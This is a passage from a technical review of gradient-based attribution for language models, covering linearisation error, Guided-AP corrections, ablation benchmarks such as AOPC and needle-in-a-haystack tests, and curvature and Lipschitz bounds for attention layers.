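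The gradient can remain the best linear explanation for large steps if the network is linear over the whole range or if $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,E(\delta)]$ is zero. This expectation is zero if the curvature is constant and steps are equally likely in either direction, because the errors for $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equal and the terms cancel. The individual predictions would still be wrong. Token removal lacks this symmetry because zeroing always moves the embedding towards zero.

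Familiar attribution methods correspond to particular distributions of perturbations. If each perturbation sets one input feature to zero, multiplying $\Phi^*$ by the input gives the effect of removing each feature on its own, which is occlusion. If the perturbations remove random subsets of features with suitable probabilities, the same product gives Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over subsets of the other features. Two explanations can therefore disagree because each is best for a different distribution of perturbations.

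The published numbers for infidelity come from images. On handwritten digits, with perturbations towards a noisy blank image, the gradient's infidelity was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for Integrated Gradients and 0.51 for the explanation fitted to those perturbations. The fitted explanation was bound to do well because it minimises infidelity. In a separate test, 16 people had to infer whether a classifier relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. They were right 47% of the time with gradient explanations, which is about chance, and 88% with the explanation that minimised infidelity.

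Fitting $\Phi^*$ requires true effects, so it gives up the main advantage of gradient scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly fit a linear model to random ablations of a language model's sources, learning one weight per source. They report that such models can often rank the effects of new ablations well. This result does not extend to the gradient, because the weights are fitted to large changes and the gradient reflects only infinitesimal ones.

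### Guided-AP

Zhang, Zheng and Wang still use the gradient, but learn its errors from a small number of real interventions. Their method, Guided-AP, corrects attribution patching, so it applies to internal activations. It depends on the errors sharing a pattern, which the researchers found both within a prompt and across prompts.

Within one prompt, Guided-AP measures 256 neurons per layer exactly. It first sorts all the neurons by the magnitude of their estimates, divides them into eight groups of equal size, and draws a pilot sample of 64 neurons equally from the groups. Patching these neurons reveals their linearisation errors. The method then adds the median pilot error $c$ to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron:

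$$\text{corrected estimate}_i = \hat\Delta_i + c.$$

The median is the constant that minimises total absolute error in the sample, and a few extreme errors hardly affect it. The other 192 measurements give the true effects of the neurons with the largest estimates, and these true effects replace the estimates.

The comparison method spends the same running time on checking the largest estimates and leaves the rest alone. On Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP had a mean absolute error 17–26% lower on three tasks. The improvement was 11–24% on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B. A subset of the Gemma prompts shows the sizes involved, with summed absolute errors as a percentage of summed absolute effects:

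| Method | Object recipient | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
| Checking the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

The plain estimates were already accurate by this measure. This does not contradict the 42–69% errors that Zhang and Wang found on facts, because they used a different output and normalised the errors of only five components by the range of effects. The errors here are small enough for rounding to affect the results. On the object task, the 17.4% improvement fell to 10.1% when Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against effects from the 64-bit final step, and recovered to 16.3% when they also used that step to recompute the correction.

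Guided-AP took one to three seconds per layer on these prompts, while patching every neuron took 53 to 125 seconds. Replacing some checks with a pilot sample helps only if the shift removes more error than those checks would have. It did here because many errors had the same sign. In 43–51% of prompt-layer combinations, at least three quarters of the neurons had errors of the same sign.

When the researchers took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the total error rose in eight of nine settings. On the object task in Gemma, it almost doubled. Testing only the highest-scored tokens and assuming the others have similar errors risks the same mistake.

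The second version of Guided-AP learns each component's error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues applied it to attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts for each task. They then added each head's average measured error to its average estimate on 100 new groups. On the facts task, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% and 79% in the two models, without any new patching. Averaging over prompts had not removed the errors because most had the same sign.

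The correction made the averages 52% worse for Qwen2.5 on the object task. A likely cause is that heads were again chosen for exact measurement because their estimates were large, so a head's measured errors came from unusual prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and less than twice its magnitude. For subject–verb agreement, the researchers could not establish a benefit. Where the correction did help, the analysis had to cover roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much computation as learning the correction had used.

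Zhang and colleagues did not test input tokens. A learned correction would be most useful for prompts of many thousands of tokens, since ablating every token in a short prompt is practical. The correction would work only if the tokens' errors also had a common direction. The one-sided error from the final softmax gives some reason to expect this for log-probabilities, although earlier layers could offset it.

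## Whether ablation rankings vindicate Jacobian scores

Much of the evidence offered for Jacobian scores comes from benchmarks that ablate the highest-scored input tokens together, rather than internal activations, and measure how much the prediction worsens. These benchmarks use the scores only to rank the tokens, so a good result does not prove that linearisation error does little harm, even though they run the real network after a large change.

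### AOPC and comprehensiveness

The comprehensiveness test comes from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that give reasons for their outputs. An experimenter deletes the tokens that an explanation picks out and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A larger fall counts as better. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) repeats such a test at several sizes and averages the results. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest scores and $x^{\setminus S_k}$ the input after their ablation. For the log-probability of a target word $w$,

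$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \Big( \log p_w(x) - \log p_w\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big) \Big),$$

where $K$ is the list of sizes. The scores enter this formula only by determining the sets $S_k$, as the definitions in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make explicit. Infidelity, by contrast, compares the scores with the measured changes and so depends on their size.

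A small example shows how much error AOPC can miss. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the target word's logit exceeds the other's by $s$, so the target's log-probability is $\log \sigma(s)$. Four tokens add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to $s$, and the rest of the text contributes −8, so $s = 6$. The slope of $\log\sigma$ at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025.

| Token | Contribution to $s$ | First-order estimate of removal | True effect |
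|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −0.012 | −0.311 |
| B | 4 | −0.010 | −0.124 |
| C | 3 | −0.007 | −0.046 |
| D | 2 | −0.005 | −0.016 |

The first-order estimates are too small by factors of 25, 13, 6 and 3, but they rank the tokens correctly. Removing A lowers the log-probability by 0.31, removing A and B lowers it by 3.05, and removing A, B and C lowers it by 6.00, so the AOPC over these three steps is 3.12. This is the highest possible AOPC, because the output depends only on $s$ and each step removes as much of $s$ as possible. The first-order estimate of the same average is 0.021, about 145 times too small.

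An explanation that gets the effect of every single removal wrong can score higher on comprehensiveness than one that gets them all right. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20, in which removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The explanation $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ therefore has no error for any single removal, and removing its top two features together lowers the output by 14. The explanation $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ is wrong about every feature, but removing its top two together lowers the output by 19, so it scores higher. The third and fourth features are largely redundant with each other, so their joint importance appears only when both are removed.

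An AOPC score also depends on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models with four features each, using the exact contributions as scores. The model with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 gets an AOPC of 0.75, and the one with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 gets 0.90 because it relies on fewer features. For trained text classifiers on one dataset of short reviews, the best AOPC that any ordering could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. The paper therefore rescales each score between the worst and best values attainable for that model and input. Without this rescaling, a higher AOPC for one model than for another is not evidence that gradients describe the first model better.

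Comprehensiveness can even improve without any change to the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure that recognises ablated inputs and treats them differently. On one of the ERASER datasets, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly assigned scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. The gaming was deliberate, but it shows how heavily comprehensiveness depends on a model's behaviour on inputs with missing tokens.

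### The Jacobian Scopes benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested their three scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using two tasks with 1,000 passages each. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a narrative passage of at least 50 words. In IWSLT2017, it reads a German sentence from a TED talk and most of an English translation, then predicts the translation's last word. They ranked the input tokens by each score, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zero vectors, and recorded the change in the correct word's log-probability. A more negative change is better.

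The comparison included random ablation, Integrated Gradients with 20 points on its path, and the norm version of input times gradient. The standard errors were 0.01 or 0.02.

| Model and task | Random | Integrated Gradients | Input × gradient | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
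| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
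| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

The scale of these numbers is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe them as averages over the three ablation rates, but their formula adds up the area under the curve without dividing by its width:

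$$0.025\,d_5 + 0.075\,d_{10} + 0.05\,d_{20},$$

where $d_k$ is the change after ablating the top $k$ per cent. The weights sum to 0.15. If −1.81 is an average, the log-probability fell by 1.81, but if it comes from the formula as printed, with the rates written as fractions, the average fall was about 12. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by dividing a similar area by the largest ablated fraction. The missing divisor is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

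For each model and task, Liu and colleagues then compared the best of their three scores with the better of the two baselines, passage by passage. Their score did significantly better in 10 of the 12 cases, with a mean advantage of 0.029 to 0.162, or roughly 3% to 12% of the baseline's score. The result for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B, by 0.145. The researchers picked the best methods using the same passages on which they tested them. This favours their own scores, because they had more of them to choose from, but it is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

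These wins are weak evidence about linearisation error, because Fisher Scope and input times gradient both rely on a local derivative at the original input. The benchmark does not include a ranking of tokens by their true single-token effects, which would have shown how much accuracy is lost by ranking with gradients. It also does not estimate the best attainable AOPC.

Liu and colleagues were surprised that Fisher and Temperature Scopes did so well, since neither depends on which word is correct. They suggest that the tokens that shift the whole predicted distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. A second explanation, compatible with the first, is that zeroing certain tokens may disrupt the network so badly that almost any correct word would lose probability. A score that ranked those tokens highly would then do well on the benchmark, even if they contained no evidence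 for the word.

### Padding tokens instead of zeros

The rerun with padding tokens uses the same rankings, so any change in a method's AOPC comes from the intervention. The table gives the LAMBADA results for Fisher Scope and random ablation. The margin is the difference between them.

| Model | Zeros: random | Zeros: Fisher | Margin | Padding: random | Padding: Fisher | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
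| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.32 | 1.06 | −0.41 | −1.69 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.17 | 0.94 | −0.34 | −1.37 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.77 | 1.42 | −0.51 | −2.11 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.41 | 1.12 | −0.54 | −1.86 | 1.32 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −1.67 | 1.25 | −0.63 | −0.80 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.81 | 1.52 | −0.25 | −0.52 | 0.27 |

Replacing the same tokens with padding instead of zeros slightly increased Fisher Scope's lead over random ablation in the LLaMA and Qwen models. In both Gemma models, the lead shrank to less than a fifth of its former size, even though Gemma-3 4B had shown the largest lead with zeros.

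Liu and colleagues conclude that their main finding is robust because one of their scores had the best or equal-best mean in all 12 cases. The order of the methods mostly held for LLaMA and Qwen. But there was hardly any order to preserve for Gemma-3 1B, where every gradient method scored −0.80 or −0.81 on LAMBADA and between −1.02 and −1.04 on translation.

Integrated Gradients also lost its one clear win, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, when tokens were ablated with padding instead of zeros. It scored −0.42, behind Fisher Scope at −0.46 and Temperature Scope at −0.48. Temperature Scope had been the worst of the gradient methods here with zeroing. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention layers may explain the original result, but architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because both runs used the same model. Zeroing may suit Integrated Gradients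 better than padding because the method follows a path from zero vectors to the real embeddings, although it still lost in most of the other cases with zeroing.

### From a good AOPC to causal relevance

According to Liu and colleagues, a good AOPC implies that "local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance". Their results support a weaker claim. Replacing the tokens that Fisher Scope ranked highest with zero vectors did 3.4 to 6.7 times as much damage as replacing random ones, depending on the model and task. This gap would not exist if linearisation error scrambled the order completely. The scores are therefore a good starting point for finding a group of tokens that matter together under zero-vector ablation.

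The claim does not extend to the order of tokens within the group. In a 100-token passage, the three ablations remove the top 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Reordering tokens within the top five, the next five, the next ten or the remaining eighty leaves the AOPC unchanged. One of the top five tokens might account for the entire fall while the other four have no effect. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a particular word in a heatmap mattered.

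It also cannot validate the size of a score, as the example with four tokens shows. Liu and colleagues' data suggest that ranking and size are only loosely connected. Fisher Scope uses only the direction of greatest sensitivity. Including 256 directions captured far more of the total sensitivity but improved the AOPC only marginally.

The benchmark also doesn't establish whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. All three Scopes are norms, so they have no sign to test. AOPC does penalise a ranking for placing opposing tokens near the top, since ablating them raises the log-probability, but supporting tokens in the same group can hide that rise. If ablating one token lowers the log-probability by 3, ablating another raises it by 1, and the two don't interact, ablating both still lowers it by 2.

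### The needle-in-a-haystack test

A harsher test measures how much of the total score goes to tokens that ought to matter. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message in a long irrelevant text. One message was "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the prompt ended by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every input token for its influence on the answer and scaled the scores to sum to one. The hit ratio is the share that went to the system prompt (the opening instructions), the message and the question. The rest of the prompt is distractor text.

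They compared gradient scores with several alternatives. TokenSHAP runs the model on sampled subsets of the tokens, and AtMan perturbs the attention scores. TDD projects hidden states onto the vocabulary. AT2, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, combines attention weights using coefficients learned from ablations.

Zhang and colleagues also propose their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). It adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to every attention score that token $i$ receives, in all heads and layers, and then minimises

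$$-\log p_{\text{bias}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $p_{\text{bias}}(w)$ is the probability of the answer with these biases in place. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, discourages large biases on many tokens. After 50 to 200 steps of optimisation, the learned biases are the scores.

The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. The last two columns give the average score of a relevant token divided by that of a distractor token. These values can be calculated from the hit ratios and the uniform row, which gives the proportion of relevant tokens.

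| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ distractor, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ distractor, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
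| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method gave more than 90% of its total score to the distractors, and the two gradient methods gave them about 98% or more. The figures were similar for a second model tested at that length, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

In Mistral, the decline that Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in long contexts comes mostly from the growing number of distractors, which rose roughly tenfold while the number of relevant tokens stayed at about 72. The gradient norm favoured relevant tokens by a factor of about 1.5 at both lengths. Thousands of small positive scores add up, however well a method ranks the few large ones. In LLaMA-2 7B, some of the deterioration was real. The factor for input times gradient fell from 1.7 at 1,000 tokens to 0.9 at 4,000, slightly worse than uniform scores.

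The same paper includes a test in which only the order of the scores matters. The researchers deleted the lowest-scored tokens from long documents and measured how often a model still answered questions correctly. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 79.6% after they removed the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient norm, compared with 45.5% after they removed half at random. After they removed 95%, accuracy was 10.1% with gradient norm, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with ABO. Gradient norm can therefore separate the more useful half of a long prompt from the less useful half, but it is poor at finding the few tokens that matter most.

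### How much of the misattribution is linearisation error

Linearisation probably accounts for only a small part of the low hit ratios. TokenSHAP and AtMan change the input or the attention scores and run the network, so neither relies on a derivative. Both still left over 96% of the score on distractors at 10,000 tokens in Mistral, and even ABO left about 85%. Moving from a gradient score to an existing alternative raised the hit ratio by at most 4.4 percentage points at that length, while the shortfall was about 98. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearisation. For example, TokenSHAP estimates thousands of values from a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise can add to the distractors' total.

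Saturation in the final softmax cannot be responsible, because it shrinks every token's score by the same factor, and that factor cancels when the scores are scaled to sum to one. Saturation inside attention could contribute, because it could hide the effect of the words that directed a head to "Yin" and so lower the message's share.

Gradient norm is also subject to direction mismatch, which can raise a distractor's score. Zhang and colleagues' heatmap for AT2 shows high scores on punctuation and common function words. They attribute this to confusion between tokens that dominate attention and tokens that contribute to the answer. Attention sinks may explain some of it, in which case part of the score could reflect a real effect of removing the token.

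This possibility undermines the benchmark's main assumption that the distractors have no causal influence on the answer. They do not contain the password, but they receive some of the attention and alter the hidden states at later positions. Removing one of them could change the answer's log-probability slightly, and thousands of slight changes might add up to a substantial share of the total effect. Measuring this would require ablating each token in turn. If the hit ratio calculated from those true effects were also low, the low gradient-based ratio would accurately reflect the network's behaviour. If it were close to 100%, comparing it with the hit ratio from first-order estimates for the same ablations would show how much linearisation had distorted the ratio.

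## Bounding the error without running the ablation

An upper limit on the linearisation error would show when a first-order estimate is safe to use, without ablating every token. An analyst can calculate this limit if they know how sharply the network can curve between the original input and the ablated one. That curvature is hard to determine for transformers, and most of the limits researchers have proved are too loose for a change as large as removing a token.

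### The quadratic bound

The exact error is the integral of $(1-u)\,\delta^\top H(u)\,\delta$ along the path. For any Hessian $H$, the size of $\delta^\top H \delta$ is at most $\|H\|\,\|\delta\|^2$, where the norm $\|H\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. Let $M$ be the largest value of $\|H(u)\|$ on the path. Because $1-u$ integrates to one half,

$$|E_t(\delta)| \le \tfrac12\, M\, \|\delta\|^2.$$

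The derivation is the same for an input embedding and an internal activation.

In the saturated example, removing a token moves $s$ from 4 to 0 in $f(s) = 4\,\sigma(s)$. The second derivative is largest in magnitude near $s = 1.32$, where it is 0.385. The error bound is half of this times the squared step length, 16, which gives 3.08. The actual error is 1.65. With a first-order estimate of −0.28, the bound places the true effect between −3.36 and 2.80, so it doesn't settle whether the removal raises or lowers the output.

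Knowing the sign of the curvature narrows the range. This curve bends downwards all the way from 4 to 0, so the error cannot be positive and the true effect must lie between −3.36 and −0.28. In general, if every eigenvalue on the path lies between $m$ and $M_+$, the error lies between $\tfrac12 m\|\delta\|^2$ and $\tfrac12 M_+\|\delta\|^2$. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which uses curvature to certify that classifiers withstand small perturbations, computes separate lower and upper limits for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, it uses a single constant $K$ and the range from $-K$ to $K$.

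A limit on the slope gives another bound. The error is the step length times the average difference between the slope along the path and the slope at the start, so it is at most the step length times the largest such difference. The table compares the two bounds for steps down from $s = 4$ and includes the estimate from the curvature at the starting point alone. All values are absolute.

| Length of step | Actual error | From curvature at the start | Quadratic bound | Slope bound |
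|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 3.08 | 3.72 |
| 8 | 3.29 | 2.18 | 12.32 | 7.43 |

The quadratic bound is tighter for short steps, but the slope bound is tighter for the longest one. At that length, both are looser than the limit implied by the output's range of 0 to 4.

Error bounds also guarantee the order of two tokens if their estimates differ by more than the sum of their bounds. The earlier example compared the saturated token with a linear token whose effect was −0.5. Their estimates differ by only 0.22, far less than the sum of their bounds, 3.08, so the estimated order is not guaranteed, and it was in fact wrong.

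### Certificates, estimates and searches

The figure of 3.08 is a guaranteed upper bound on the error, because the curvature provably never exceeds 0.385. An analyst working with a language model can usually measure curvature only at chosen points, using Hessian-vector products, which gives an estimate that can be smaller than the actual error. The estimate based on curvature at the start is too small for every step in the table. Sampling both ends of the step from 4 to 0 doesn't help, because the curvature at $s = 0$ is zero. Adding the midpoint raises the estimate to 2.56, which exceeds the error in this case but isn't guaranteed to do so.

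Searching for bad perturbations gives a lower bound on the worst case. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define a local linearity measure for image classifiers:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big| f(x+\delta) - f(x) - g^\top \delta \big|,$$

where $f$ is the classifier's loss and $g$ its gradient at $x$. This is the largest absolute linearisation error within a distance $\varepsilon$. An optimiser looks for the maximum by adjusting $\delta$, and whatever error it finds is a lower bound on $\gamma$. A large value proves that the linear estimate can fail at that distance, but a small one may only mean that the search missed the worst direction.

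For input tokens, even the exact value of $\gamma$ can be far larger than the error for any real replacement because, like the gradient norm, it covers directions that lead to no word. Restricting the search to real replacements would mean running the ablations.

### The bounds in HETA

Pramanik and colleagues give error bounds for input tokens in an appendix to their paper on HETA. For a change $\delta$ to one token's embedding, they state that the linearisation error has magnitude at most

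$$\tfrac12\, \lambda_{\max}\big(H(\xi)\big)\, \|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the top eigenvalue and $\xi$ is some point on the path. The formula needs the largest *absolute* eigenvalue. In the saturated example the second derivative is negative between 4 and 0, so the printed formula would put a negative ceiling on an absolute error of 1.65. With eigenvalues of 1 and −10 it would allow an error of 0.5 for a step of length one, although a step along the more strongly curved direction produces an error of 5.

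Pramanik and colleagues use the correct norm in a later lemma. Neither version can be computed, because $\xi$ is unknown, but taking the worst point on the path turns both into the quadratic bound.

The same lemma includes a lower bound of $\tfrac12\mu\|\delta\|^2$ on the error, which fails when positive and negative curvatures cancel. The bound holds if all the eigenvalues have the same sign, but $\mu$ can be no larger than the smallest absolute eigenvalue, so one flat direction among thousands reduces the bound to zero.

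According to a further theorem, HETA's combined score reconstructs the effect with strictly smaller error than either a gradient-only or a KL-only reconstruction when the step is small enough. The theorem's upper bound on HETA's error is a term that shrinks with the square of the step length minus a term that shrinks only in proportion to the length. If the token has any curvature of its own and the score gives curvature a positive weight, this bound is negative for short enough steps. An absolute error cannot be negative, so the theorem cannot hold as stated.

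### CausalPrune's bound for each token

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, propose a bound that takes account of the token's direction. Their method speeds up vision-language models, which read pictures as well as text, by discarding image tokens. These are input vectors that represent parts of a picture. The true effect, in their definition, is the length of the change in the logit vector when a token's embedding $v$ is masked. Their gradient score is the norm of the coordinate-wise product of $v$ and the gradient of the loss. They claim that the two differ by at most

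$$\tfrac12\, |\Lambda_v|\, \|v\|^2 + O(\|v\|^3), \qquad \Lambda_v = \frac{v^\top H(0)\, v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

$\Lambda_v$ is a Rayleigh quotient, the curvature in the direction of $v$ alone. It can be much smaller than the largest eigenvalue, and it makes sense to use because removing the token moves the embedding along a known line.

Multiplying out gives a leading term equal to the size of the half-Hessian term at the zeroed embedding. This term estimates the error but does not bound it, because it leaves out how the curvature changes along the path. In the saturated example, the second derivative at zero is zero, so the entire error of 1.65 is in the cubic term. Zheng and colleagues derive a bound on the cubic term from their smoothness assumption. However, that assumption restricts only second derivatives near the actual tokens, whereas the cubic term depends on third derivatives along the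 whole path to zero.

The inequality can fail even in a linear network. For the output $3a + 4b$ and the embedding $(4, -3)$, zeroing the embedding doesn't change the output, but the coordinate-wise product of the gradient and the embedding has norm 17.0. If the output itself serves as the loss, the curvature is zero, so the bound allows no gap between the two values. The proof treats the norm of the coordinate-wise product as approximately equal to the dot product, which ignores the difference in direction between the gradient and the embedding.

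The score also uses the gradient of the loss, which can be tiny when the model is confident, while the true effect is a change in the logits. The bound uses the distance from $v$ to zero, but the masked token is a learned embedding initialised to the average image token.

Zheng and colleagues expect the curvature to be small because a well-trained model sits near a flat minimum of the loss. But training reaches that minimum by adjusting the weights, and flatness with respect to the weights does not imply flatness with respect to an image token, whose changes the bound concerns.

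Zheng and colleagues also prove that if every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true effect, and the kept and discarded tokens' true effects are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the method keeps the right tokens. The proof is sound, but using it requires a trustworthy $\varepsilon$. As evidence that the gap is large enough in practice, they cite the large drop in accuracy after pruning, but neither $\varepsilon$ nor the effect of any single token can be determined from that drop.

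The gradient score can still be useful without the guarantee. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 of 576 image tokens preserved 97.6% of the model's benchmark performance with the gradient score alone and 99.7% with the complete method. Like AOPC, this result tests only the choice of tokens.

### Attention has no global constant

A certificate for a whole network has to be built from constants for its layers. The usual constant is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ such that moving the input a given distance moves the output at most $K$ times that distance. If an output has Lipschitz constant $K$ with respect to a token's embedding, the true effect and the first-order estimate are each at most $K\|\delta\|$ in size, so the error is at most $2K\|\delta\|$. The quadratic bound needs the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, often called the curvature constant.

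Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their result concerns the vectors entering an attention layer, which are internal activations everywhere except at the start of the network. The proof is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. Position $i$ then attends to position $j$ with a weight proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$. If $x_i = 0$, all $N$ weights are equal and the output is the mean of the inputs. The derivative at that point is

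$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac1N.$$

Widely spread inputs make the attention shift abruptly as $x_i$ leaves zero, and nothing limits how widely they can spread.

With $a = 1$ and inputs of 0, 10 and −10, the derivative at the zero input is 67, so the first-order estimate for moving that input to 1 is a rise of 67. But the output rises by 10, because attention only averages its inputs. With inputs of 0, 100 and −100, the estimate is 6,667 and the true rise is 100.

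Zero-vector ablation creates the same zero vector used in this proof, so a gradient taken at the ablated end could be very large. However, transformers usually normalise vectors before attention, which limits their length. Kim and colleagues point out that attention has a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, although the constant depends on the range of those inputs. They also designed a version of attention, based on the distance between queries and keys, that has a finite constant for all inputs, but using it requires training a new model.

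For inputs within a fixed radius, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the constant of standard attention grows at most like $\sqrt n$ with the number of tokens $n$, and that over some range of lengths it does grow that fast. For very long sequences a different bound applies, which does not depend on $n$. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) states it for a single head and inputs of length at most $r$, crediting Geshkovski and colleagues (2023):

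$$\|W_V\|\,\big(1 + 3\|A\| r^2\big)\, e^{2\|A\| r^2},$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. If both norms are 1, the bound is about 30 for $r = 1$ and 39,000 for $r = 2$. A normalised vector with 2,000 coordinates has a length of about 45 before the learned scaling. Even with $\|A\| = 0.01$ and $\|W_V\| = 1$, the bound at that length is about $10^{19}$. It is finite and valid, but it rules out almost nothing.

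Little had changed by 2026. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), both single-head and multi-head attention have explicit Lipschitz bounds within restricted regions, but usually none for arbitrary inputs.

Bounds on curvature are scarcer than these bounds on slope. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) bounds the Hessian of the loss for a self-attention block, but with respect to the attention weights instead of the inputs, so the bound cannot serve as $M$ for removing a token. Its largest terms also grow with the sixth power of the norm of the input matrix, so doubling the inputs multiplies them by 64.

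Normalisation keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but its own curvature can be extremely large. In the earlier example of a vector shrinking to zero, the normalised size has a peak curvature of about 86,000, which gives a quadratic bound of about 43,000 when the actual error is 1. The bound is so loose because it applies the peak curvature to the whole path. The normalised size always lies between 0 and 1, so its range gives a far tighter bound.

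### Curvature through many layers

Suppose a layer $h$ feeds into a later function $g$. Let $L$ stand for a limit on slope and $C$ for a limit on curvature. The chain rule for second derivatives then gives

$$C_{g \circ h} \le C_g L_h^2 + L_g C_h.$$

The curvature of two composed layers is at most the later layer's curvature times the square of the earlier layer's slope, plus the later layer's slope times the earlier layer's curvature. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network.

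The weakness of this approach is that the slope limits compound quickly across layers. For 32 layers, each with curvature limit $c$, the total is $32c$ if no layer can stretch a displacement, about $3{,}900c$ if each can stretch it by 10%, and about $2.5 \times 10^{11}c$ if each can stretch it by 50%. Residual connections make stretching hard to rule out, because a layer that adds its output to its input has a slope limit of one plus the limit for the added part, even if the added part shrinks the displacement.

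*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm that applies this principle to smooth networks, and uses the resulting bounds to certify classifiers against small perturbations. Adding the bound to the training objective raised certified accuracy. The paper leaves tighter bounds for deeper networks to future work.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses* also adds up contributions from each layer, and requires an activation function with bounded first and second derivatives, such as GELU but not ReLU. The paper's bound also applies to the difference between two logits, using the difference between their rows of the final weight matrix in place of a single row. Neither method covers attention.

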